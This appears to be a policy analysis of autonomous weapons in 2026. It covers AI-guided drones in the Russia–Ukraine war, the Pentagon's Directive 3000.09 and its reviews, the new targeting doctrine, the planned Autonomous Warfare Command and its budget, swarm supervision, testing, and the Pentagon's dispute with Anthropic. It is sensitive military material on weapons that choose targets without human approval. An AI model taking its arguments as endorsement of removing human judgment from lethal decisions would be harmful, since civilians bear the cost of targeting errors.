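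Ukrainian soldiers ask Frontline Robotics for ways to let one person control several machines, the company's Mykyta Rozhkov told Business Insider, according to Focus. Its newest reconnaissance drone can fly to an area and return almost at the press of a button, much like the transit flights that the US Air Force hoped to automate in 2009. Azhnyuk hopes that full autonomy will multiply the strength of Ukraine's FPV forces by a hundred, but his current product needs a pilot to select each target.

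Operators in Ukraine also need protection, because they work close enough to the front to be targets and Russian forces hunt for them. Planners elsewhere treated danger mainly as a reason to take people out of the vehicle. Moving pilots farther back reduces their risk without any autonomy, but a launch crew still has to go near the front.

### Weapons that may choose their own targets

The Hornet is a drone with a wingspan of about two metres, made by Perennial Autonomy (formerly Swift Beat), a company founded by Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google. Ukrainian crews launch it towards an area, where it can find and track targets by itself, according to experts in a BBC report quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). Nick Brown of the defence information company Janes said that Ukraine could send hundreds of them more than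 100 miles. By May 2026, Hornets were so numerous that they sometimes filmed each other over Russian supply roads, according to *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks* (Euromaidan Press, 2026).

Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who analyses lessons from the fighting for Ukraine's 413th Regiment, described the Hornet differently, saying that it stays in touch with its operator through the Starlink satellite network and that its lock helps when a steep dive breaks the connection. He also said that all the systems in the field have a human in the loop, the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN (2026) reports.

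The accounts are compatible if the Hornet's software finds trucks and its operator approves one before the dive. Neither makes clear what the drone does if it loses the link before anyone has approved a target. Approval may also involve less human judgment than it used to. Radio Svoboda (2026) quotes someone praising software that detects a target a kilometre away and puts a square around it when the pilot may not see it. A pilot who accepts that square is relying on the software to identify the target, much as the Patriot crews relied on their system in 2003.

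The evidence of full autonomy is stronger for Russian drones. The V2U, a small attack drone, carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer and a neural network that picks out vehicles and people. The drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems that an operator could have used to control them. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of communication. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

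The missing modem is much better evidence of autonomy than a brochure, because a pilot cannot steer a drone without a link. Bondar also cites a May 2025 attack in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route, circled over vehicles and civilians, and then struck. This is weaker evidence because a person might have redirected the group. V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems.

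On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It carried a Jetson Orin computer but no radio antenna, and Ukrainian investigators concluded that it had chosen its final target itself. TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty* reports these findings, citing the New York Times. If the investigators are right, the drone met the American definition of an autonomous weapon system. However, the investigators work for one side in the war, and it is easier to establish from wreckage that nobody was steering than what the software had identified as its target.

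Recognition software is prone to mistakes in scenes unlike its training examples. In a collection from West Point's Modern War Institute (2025), Jules Hurst describes a test in which a program that easily recognised vehicles on the road made startling errors when the vehicles were overturned. Hurst thinks such software should not run unsupervised unless its mistakes do little harm, can be reversed or are limited by other controls.

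An enemy can also cause mistakes by using dummy vehicles or camouflage. CSIS reports that Ukrainian software can identify some decoys that fool people, but that engineers have to retrain it as the enemy changes its decoys. An operator cannot correct a drone in flight if it has no data link.

### Swarms, interceptors and ground robots

Manufacturers have promised swarms for years. In 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt presented an aircraft that would command up to ten small drones and reassign their tasks in flight. Bondar found no evidence that anyone had used the system, and by August 2025 the company appeared to be heading for bankruptcy. Ukraine had carried out only small experiments with swarms by early 2025. The V2U may come closest to a swarm, since groups of six or seven fly together and seem to recognise each other by markings painted on their wings. Bondar warns that the role of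 the markings is inferred from pictures. Flying in formation would still fall well short of the fully autonomous swarm at the top of the Pentagon's old scale.

Interceptors are small, fast drones that ram other drones or explode beside them, including the Shaheds that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities at night. Autonomy is promising for interceptors because their targets are fast, Ukraine is large and few civilians are in the sky during a raid. Yet in October 2025 most Ukrainian interceptors still depended on skilled pilots to chase targets manually, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025). Azhnyuk, whose other company was testing an interceptor, said that Ukrainian models lacked the AI of Merops, a system from Schmidt's company.

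Ground robots have replaced soldiers in some places, but people still operate them. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People controlled all of them remotely. Ukraine has a strong reason to fight this way. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that the country is short of infantry and that machines increasingly hold its front line. In November 2026, *Ukraine Pulls Off First-of-Its-Kind Drone Assault Across Dnipro*, from the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, described marines using an aerial drone to carry an explosive robot over the Dnipro, where it destroyed a Russian drone crew's position. Russian drones also attack Ukraine's ground robots.

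### Whether full autonomy is unavoidable

Countermeasures have forced both sides to keep changing their drones. In mid-2026 the 413th Regiment said it had stopped 696 Russian drones, including 50 Molniyas, in 19 days by jamming alone, according to Antena 3's *Armata ucraineană a distrus 696 de drone rusești*. Bondar writes that all mass-produced Molniyas have terminal guidance, but this guidance protects the drone only after the pilot has locked on to a target, so a jammer that breaks the link earlier can still defeat the drone.

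This gives both armies a reason to move the lock-on earlier, and eventually to let software choose the target. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, predicted that autonomous drones would one day fight each other. While in office, he offered foreign companies Ukrainian combat data to train their AI in return for faster development of autonomous systems, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports that Valeriy Zaluzhnyi, a former commander of Ukraine's armed forces, thinks Ukraine must win the race for such weapons by 2027. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), Amy McAuliffe worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

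Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, sees both the advantages and the danger. According to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal (2026), he told the Daily Telegraph in September 2026 that the person who decides and controls the machines was still the key factor. But he also said that humanity was losing control of AI in war.

An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain in the short and medium term. He says a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could develop a fault on the way and threaten Ukrainian troops or civilians. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst quoted in the same article, says the software compares pictures with stored examples and does not understand a situation as an operator does.

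The claim that full autonomy is unavoidable is weakest near the front, where pilots can control drones through a cable that jamming does not affect. It is more persuasive for attacks far behind the front, because no cable reaches that far and the enemy may find a way to cut the satellite link. Russia removed the V2U's modem within months, so an army that decides to remove the operator may be able to do so quickly.

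## American rules on human judgment and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, does not ban drones like the V2U, which attacks without a link to an operator. It does require three senior Pentagon officials to approve such a drone before development and three to approve it again before use. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered another rewrite, and in September Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare.

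### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target. It defines selecting a target as identifying an individual target or a specific group, such as one particular formation of tanks. A drone locked on to a truck is therefore semi-autonomous, because its pilot has selected the truck. An operator who picks "tank" from a menu has not selected a target, because even a model of tank is too general to count.

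The software of a semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify possible targets, show them to the operator, time the shot and steer the weapon to its target. The operator only has to decide which targets to attack.

Both the 2012 and 2023 versions of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* exclude mines, unarmed unmanned vehicles and munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example through a wire. Excluding mines is odd by the directive's own logic, because a mine attacks without anyone selecting the target, though other rules govern mines.

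| Weapon | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that a pilot steers by fibre-optic cable until impact | probably outside the directive | no |
| Drone that follows a truck its pilot has locked on to | semi-autonomous | no |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while the crew watch | autonomous, with supervision | no |
| The same gun, set to fire at swimmers | autonomous, with supervision | yes |
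| Weapon that searches an area for tanks | autonomous | yes |

### Two reviews and the ways around them

The Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before it is developed. The weapon needs a second approval before the forces may use it, with the head of purchasing replacing the head of research. At both stages the officials consider whether commanders can exercise judgment over the weapon and whether lawyers have reviewed it. Before development, they also check that it is designed to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or ask for instructions. For example, a drone that finds no tanks in its assigned area should not continue into the next village.

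By the second review, testers must have tried the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it. They must also have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does not work as intended. If its software, targets or surroundings later change substantially, the weapon needs both reviews again.

The main exemption is for defence against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. A weapon may choose its own targets without senior review if an operator can stop it, it fires at equipment and not people, and it protects a base or vehicle with people in it. Patriot's automatic mode against missiles fits this description. The exemption makes sense given the speed of such attacks, but it relies on the operator noticing a mistake in time, which the Patriot director failed to do in 2003.

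In the 2023 version, the Department of Defense extended the exemption to weapons that protect unmanned vehicles and vessels. The case for this is weaker, because losing an unmanned boat is a financial loss rather than a loss of life. The department also dropped a sentence from 2012 requiring that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle not pick new targets if it lost its link. A weapon with a mode for picking new targets after losing its link now counts as autonomous and needs the review. The practical effect may be much the same, but jamming has made the loss of a link the most important case.

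Breaking Defense reported that the rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart for officials and a working group to advise them, but no major new limits. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Even with a waiver, lawyers must review the weapon, a requirement that also appears elsewhere in the directive. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

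### Judgment without approving each shot

The directive requires weapons that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than approval of every shot. Its *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) adds that the requirement does not mean a human is in the loop.

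Suppose a commander learns that enemy tanks are crossing a desert. She checks that no civilians or friendly troops are nearby, then releases a tank-hunting weapon that will search for 20 minutes and shut down. She may have exercised all the judgment the policy requires, even though software picks each tank. If she released the same weapon over a town without checking who was there, she would probably violate the policy, even if an operator were watching the screen.

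The United States argued in 2018 that "appropriate" has to be flexible because the right level of judgment differs between weapons and situations. This is reasonable, since a crew facing a missile has seconds to decide while a team watching a house may have days. But the directive sets no minimum, so an outsider cannot tell what level would be too low. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the rewrite of the directive a missed opportunity to clarify this. Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement" has the same weakness, although the American policy at least names the officials who must decide and lists what they must check.

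It is hard to judge how strictly those officials apply the standard. Senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons. Congress has required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and use of such weapons, but these reports go to its defence committees.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how the forces choose targets but did not announce it. Bloomberg News obtained the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report in June. A new chapter on the future states that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It says that a human in the loop now initiates each action, and predicts systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would then move from being in the loop to being on it, as the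 Air Force predicted in 2009.

Doctrine guides commanders and their staffs but does not authorise any weapon, so a tank hunter would still need the two reviews. The document as a whole is more cautious than its most quoted sentence. It warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and an appendix on earlier attempts at automation concludes that it is "not a replacement for human thinking". The document calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply any. Still, staffs use doctrine to work out what they will need, and this edition tells them to expect machines that start attacks.

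The Pentagon told Bloomberg that it "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Whether the first claim is true depends on which decisions are "critical", since a crew watching an automatic gun is on the loop rather than in it. The second claim may be true as worded. Patriot and the ships' guns can select targets in their automatic modes, but they did so long before modern AI, and the Pentagon may not count their software as AI. The statement doesn't contradict the doctrine, because it describes the present and the doctrine describes what may come next. But the statement is not a promise, and the directive doesn't require the Pentagon to keep it true.

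### Which version is in force

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to rewrite the directive. It is not clear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. Reports in the autumn on Hegseth's plans for autonomous weapons describe several new orders in detail but do not mention a new directive. This is fairly weak evidence that the Pentagon missed the deadline, because it also kept quiet about the targeting doctrine. By law it must tell the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, but it does not have to tell the public.

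The January 2023 version is thus the latest known to be public, and it remains in force unless the Pentagon has replaced it without announcing the change. Some lawyers would welcome modest changes. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls for an update, arguing that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Congress has considered writing the policy into law, which would stop a secretary of defense from changing it alone. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence policy bill that keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but spells out some of what it involves. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it chose its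 targets. The bill would also require the Pentagon to keep a register of failures and near misses, and would bar software from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

A strict reading of these terms would rule out the V2U, because nobody can supervise or stop a drone without a link. It might also rule out a tank hunter that has to work where the enemy jams every signal, which is where the Pentagon most expects to need autonomy. The committee nevertheless wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's bill is looser and mostly requires the Pentagon to update the directive itself. The two chambers have not yet agreed on a final text.

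### Project Agincourt

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 in a speech to troops at Quantico, Virginia. He wants it set up by 1 October 2027, and a team named Project Agincourt is to do the preparation. The name comes from the battle of 1415 in which English archers beat a larger army of French knights. Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader who ran the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, leads the team with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL.

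The command would have a four-star commander and, like US Cyber Command, be responsible for a type of warfare instead of a region. Hegseth also wants it to have its own people, money and power to buy equipment. Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) notes that Congress gave US Special Operations Command similar powers in 1987. Most combatant commands have to use the equipment that the Army, Navy and other services buy.

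Hegseth justifies a separate command by arguing that the services adapt too slowly. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes him as saying that Ukraine showed "the need for a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt". He wants soldiers who use drones to work directly with the companies that make them. This is a sensible lesson from a war in which each side's jammers can make last month's drone useless. But it is an argument for fast purchasing, and would apply equally to drones with no autonomy.

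On 30 November West and Strasiser sent out a one-page memo with deadlines, which Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They planned to instruct the services on robotics careers by 4 December, discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress by the end of that month and send Trump a candidate for commander by 7 January. They described the command's mission as integrating the forces and industry to build cheap unmanned systems quickly, "while winning the cost exchange". The mission statement Vincent quotes does not mention human judgment.

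The president can create the command on his own if he notifies Congress within 60 days, according to the National Law Review, but the Senate must confirm the commander. The command's special budget and purchasing powers would probably need a new law. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress did not pass one, Hegseth could delegate the powers he already has. The command would then coordinate drones but still depend on the services to pay for most of them.

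The Senate committee's bill provides for a similar command with narrower purchasing powers. The House bill does not. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for including the command in the final bill as shaky.

### From $226 million to $54 billion

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that develops drones and other unmanned systems, received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. The Pentagon's 2027 request for the group was $53.6 billion, about 237 times as much, according to *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* (Task & Purpose).

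The comparison exaggerates the increase. The Pentagon explained that the new figure covers unmanned efforts across the whole department, including training and maintenance, while the old one covered a single small office. The group could also take up to five years to spend the money. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* gives a breakdown under the name Drone Dominance Program.

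| Purpose | Request, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defending against enemy drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Software that lets machines work together | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |
| Total | 53.6 |

Less than a tenth of the request is specifically for collaborative autonomy, although some of the money for vehicles will pay for the software inside them. More than a quarter is for defending against drones. Calling the whole sum an autonomous-warfare budget therefore makes the Pentagon seem more eager to replace operators than its spending plan suggests.

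### What Congress has approved

Congress has not approved the $53.6 billion. The administration put it in a separate $350 billion request that it hoped to pass through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reported that the House had agreed in October to only $60 billion for defence by this route, mostly for munitions and current wars. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reported that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, acknowledged in December that the route was probably closed. Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

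The Senate Appropriations Committee has proposed an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group in the regular budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That would be about 13 times what the group received for 2026 but less than 6 percent of what the Pentagon wanted. In November, Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) described talks on a budget to replace the temporary one as deadlocked.

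Hegseth defends the request as a one-time investment to get from thousands of machines to hundreds of thousands and eventually millions. If Congress refuses, the Pentagon might give up some expensive conventional weapons to pay for drones, according to Emil Michael, its chief technology officer. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* instead argues that progress depends on steady annual increases and will not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone". The committee has the better argument about personnel, because the Pentagon can buy a warehouse of drones in one year but has to pay the specialists who use and repair them every year.

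### The people these plans assume

Hegseth's plans include new jobs for people as well as new machines. He ordered each service to set up career paths for "a new generation of autonomous warfighters". The day after his speech, Adam Telle, the acting secretary of the Army, ordered the service to add drone and robotics specialists to every unit that could use them. The Army already trains enlisted soldiers to operate small unmanned aircraft and warrant officers, its technical experts, as robotics technicians. Telle expects the technicians to keep their skills for a whole career and teach other soldiers. Planning for such long careers suggests that Army leaders don't expect the machines to run themselves soon.

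The number of drones is a poor guide to how many operators the forces will need. In December 2025 the Pentagon set out to buy about 340,000 small drones in two years for $1 billion. A one-way drone needs a pilot for perhaps half an hour, after which the pilot can fly another. If each crew launched five a day, fewer than 100 crews could use all of them in two years, and about 2,300 could do it in a month. The forces would need more crews than this to allow for rest, training and replacements, but still far fewer than 340,000.

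The forces need one person to direct many machines when the machines have to fly at the same time, for instance to overwhelm a ship's defences. Five hundred drones attacking at once need 500 pilots unless software does most of the flying, so the limit in this case is fan-out, the number of machines one person can direct.

DARPA's OFFSET programme aimed to let small infantry units use swarms of up to 250 aerial and ground robots in cities. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), by Julie Adams of Oregon State University and colleagues, describes the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in 2021. One commander in a virtual-reality headset directed more than 100 vehicles by giving the swarm general orders, such as to search a building, and each robot worked out its own route. Judging by sensors on the commander's body, the workload often passed the point of overload,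 but only for a few minutes at a time, and the missions still succeeded.

This is much better than the Air Force achieved with Reapers, and it shows that one person can move 100 robots around a town. However, the exercise used printed tags and radio beacons in place of the things the robots had to find, and recognising a tag is far easier than telling a fighter from a shopkeeper. If 100 armed drones each proposed a target every ten minutes, a supervisor who had to approve every target would have six seconds for each. The supervisor could let the software choose instead, but that would make the swarm an autonomous weapon and require the two reviews. DARPA was still looking for better methods in May 2026.

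### Doubts about command, doctrine and trust

The new organisations do not yet have a clear division of responsibilities. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Creates New Pentagon Role to Oversee Military Drone Programs* describes an office that Hegseth set up in June to control most unmanned systems. Its authority covers aircraft only up to the Pentagon's Group 3, a limit of about 1,300 pounds. This excludes the Reaper and the combat drones that will fly with fighters, for which the division of work between pilot and software matters most. Telle also ordered a separate Army command for autonomous systems. When reporters asked how it would relate to Hegseth's command and the Army's existing training headquarters, and who would pay for it, the Army had no answer beyond its press release.

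The plan could also blur responsibility in a battle. The new command is to define what the forces need and support the regional commanders, who direct the fighting in places such as the Pacific. Under the April doctrine, a commander answers for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area. If the new command chooses the drones, trains their operators and updates their software, a regional commander may have to answer for a drone whose behaviour the new command changed the night before. Special Operations Command has trained and equipped forces for other commanders for decades, so the arrangement can work, but soldiers, unlike drones, can explain their actions to a new commander. A plan for the command relationships was due on 30 October.

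Doctrine also lags behind the purchases. Telle wants autonomous vehicles, artillery and mine-clearing machines in service by fiscal year 2028, and told his staff to work out quickly how these would fit into at least six kinds of unit. Senate appropriators complain that lessons from recent battlefields reach American training and doctrine slowly and incompletely. The directive requires training and doctrine for a weapon to be in place before it enters service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review but not from this requirement, so a rushed purchase of them could break the policy.

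Soldiers may also be reluctant to rely on the machines. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider's *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* (2019) reports a survey of American troops who call in air strikes from the ground. These troops strongly preferred aircraft with a pilot on board, especially when their own side was under fire. The unmanned aircraft in the survey also had pilots, who sat in a ground station, so the troops objected to the pilot's distance rather than to autonomy. Paul Lushenko, an Army officer, surveyed officers at the Army's and Navy's war colleges in 2023 and found that they trusted AI-enabled weapons more when people supervised them closely. In Australia, Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt found that most of the trainee officers they surveyed would not want to deploy alongside robots that could kill without human oversight.

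Most respondents in these surveys had never used the machines they were asked about, and opinions can change quickly with experience. Distrust can also help, and the Patriot crews of 2003 would have done better with more of it. It is more useful to know whether soldiers can tell when a particular machine is likely to be wrong. The Senate bill would have the Pentagon study a related danger, that soldiers who rely on AI will lose skills they need in war.

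### The dispute with Anthropic

The most public engineering objection came from Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic was willing to loosen its terms but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

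On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic sued in two courts. One suspended the measures on 26 March, but an appeals court decision reinstated them on 8 April, according to the Congressional Research Service. By the start of October an appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

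Anthropic did not object to military work in general, and the Pentagon used the company's model, Claude, during the war with Iran. Amodei did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle either, and wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that the models were not yet reliable enough. That objection weakens as the models improve, and they have improved a great deal since February.

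The Pentagon was concerned that a supplier might restrict how it used a tool it had come to depend on. This concern has some merit, because an army cannot plan an operation around software whose maker may object halfway through, and in a democracy elected governments should decide which weapons to use. But the Pentagon could have addressed it by buying from another supplier. Barring its contractors from working with Anthropic went much further, and may discourage other companies from warning the Pentagon about weaknesses in their products.

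Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed less about the engineering than about who should decide when the technology was ready. The directive forbids the Pentagon to field an autonomous weapon that has not passed realistic tests, so an unreliable model should fail the review whatever the contract allows. The Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon was using Claude or any similar model in such a weapon. Anthropic knows more about how its models fail, and the Pentagon knows more about combat, but neither can predict how a model will behave in a war without testing it.

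### Updating the software and testing it again

The directive requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly and that testers check that each change has not damaged the safety features. These requirements are hard to meet together. In a war like Ukraine's, a weapon would be obsolete if it had to wait a year for tests after each update, but skipping the tests might lead it to attack the wrong people.

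Cheap drones make part of this problem easier. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one attack in 1,000 would hit the wrong target, testers would need about 3,000 consecutive attacks without a mistake, by the same rule that applies to flying accidents. The small drones the Pentagon is buying cost roughly $3,000 each, so the test would cost about $9 million. The same test with $20 million combat drones would be unaffordable if each attack destroyed the aircraft.

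Even if the test succeeded, software that chose the targets for all 340,000 drones and got one in 1,000 wrong would attack 340 wrong targets. The software could still be the better choice if human pilots make more mistakes, but the Pentagon would need good records of both to know. The test would also have to include civilians' vehicles, decoys and bad weather in realistic proportions, which is much harder to arrange than buying the drones.

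Under the Senate bill, the Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to make sure that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. Hegseth halved that office's staff in 2025, and the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds in its request for 2027.
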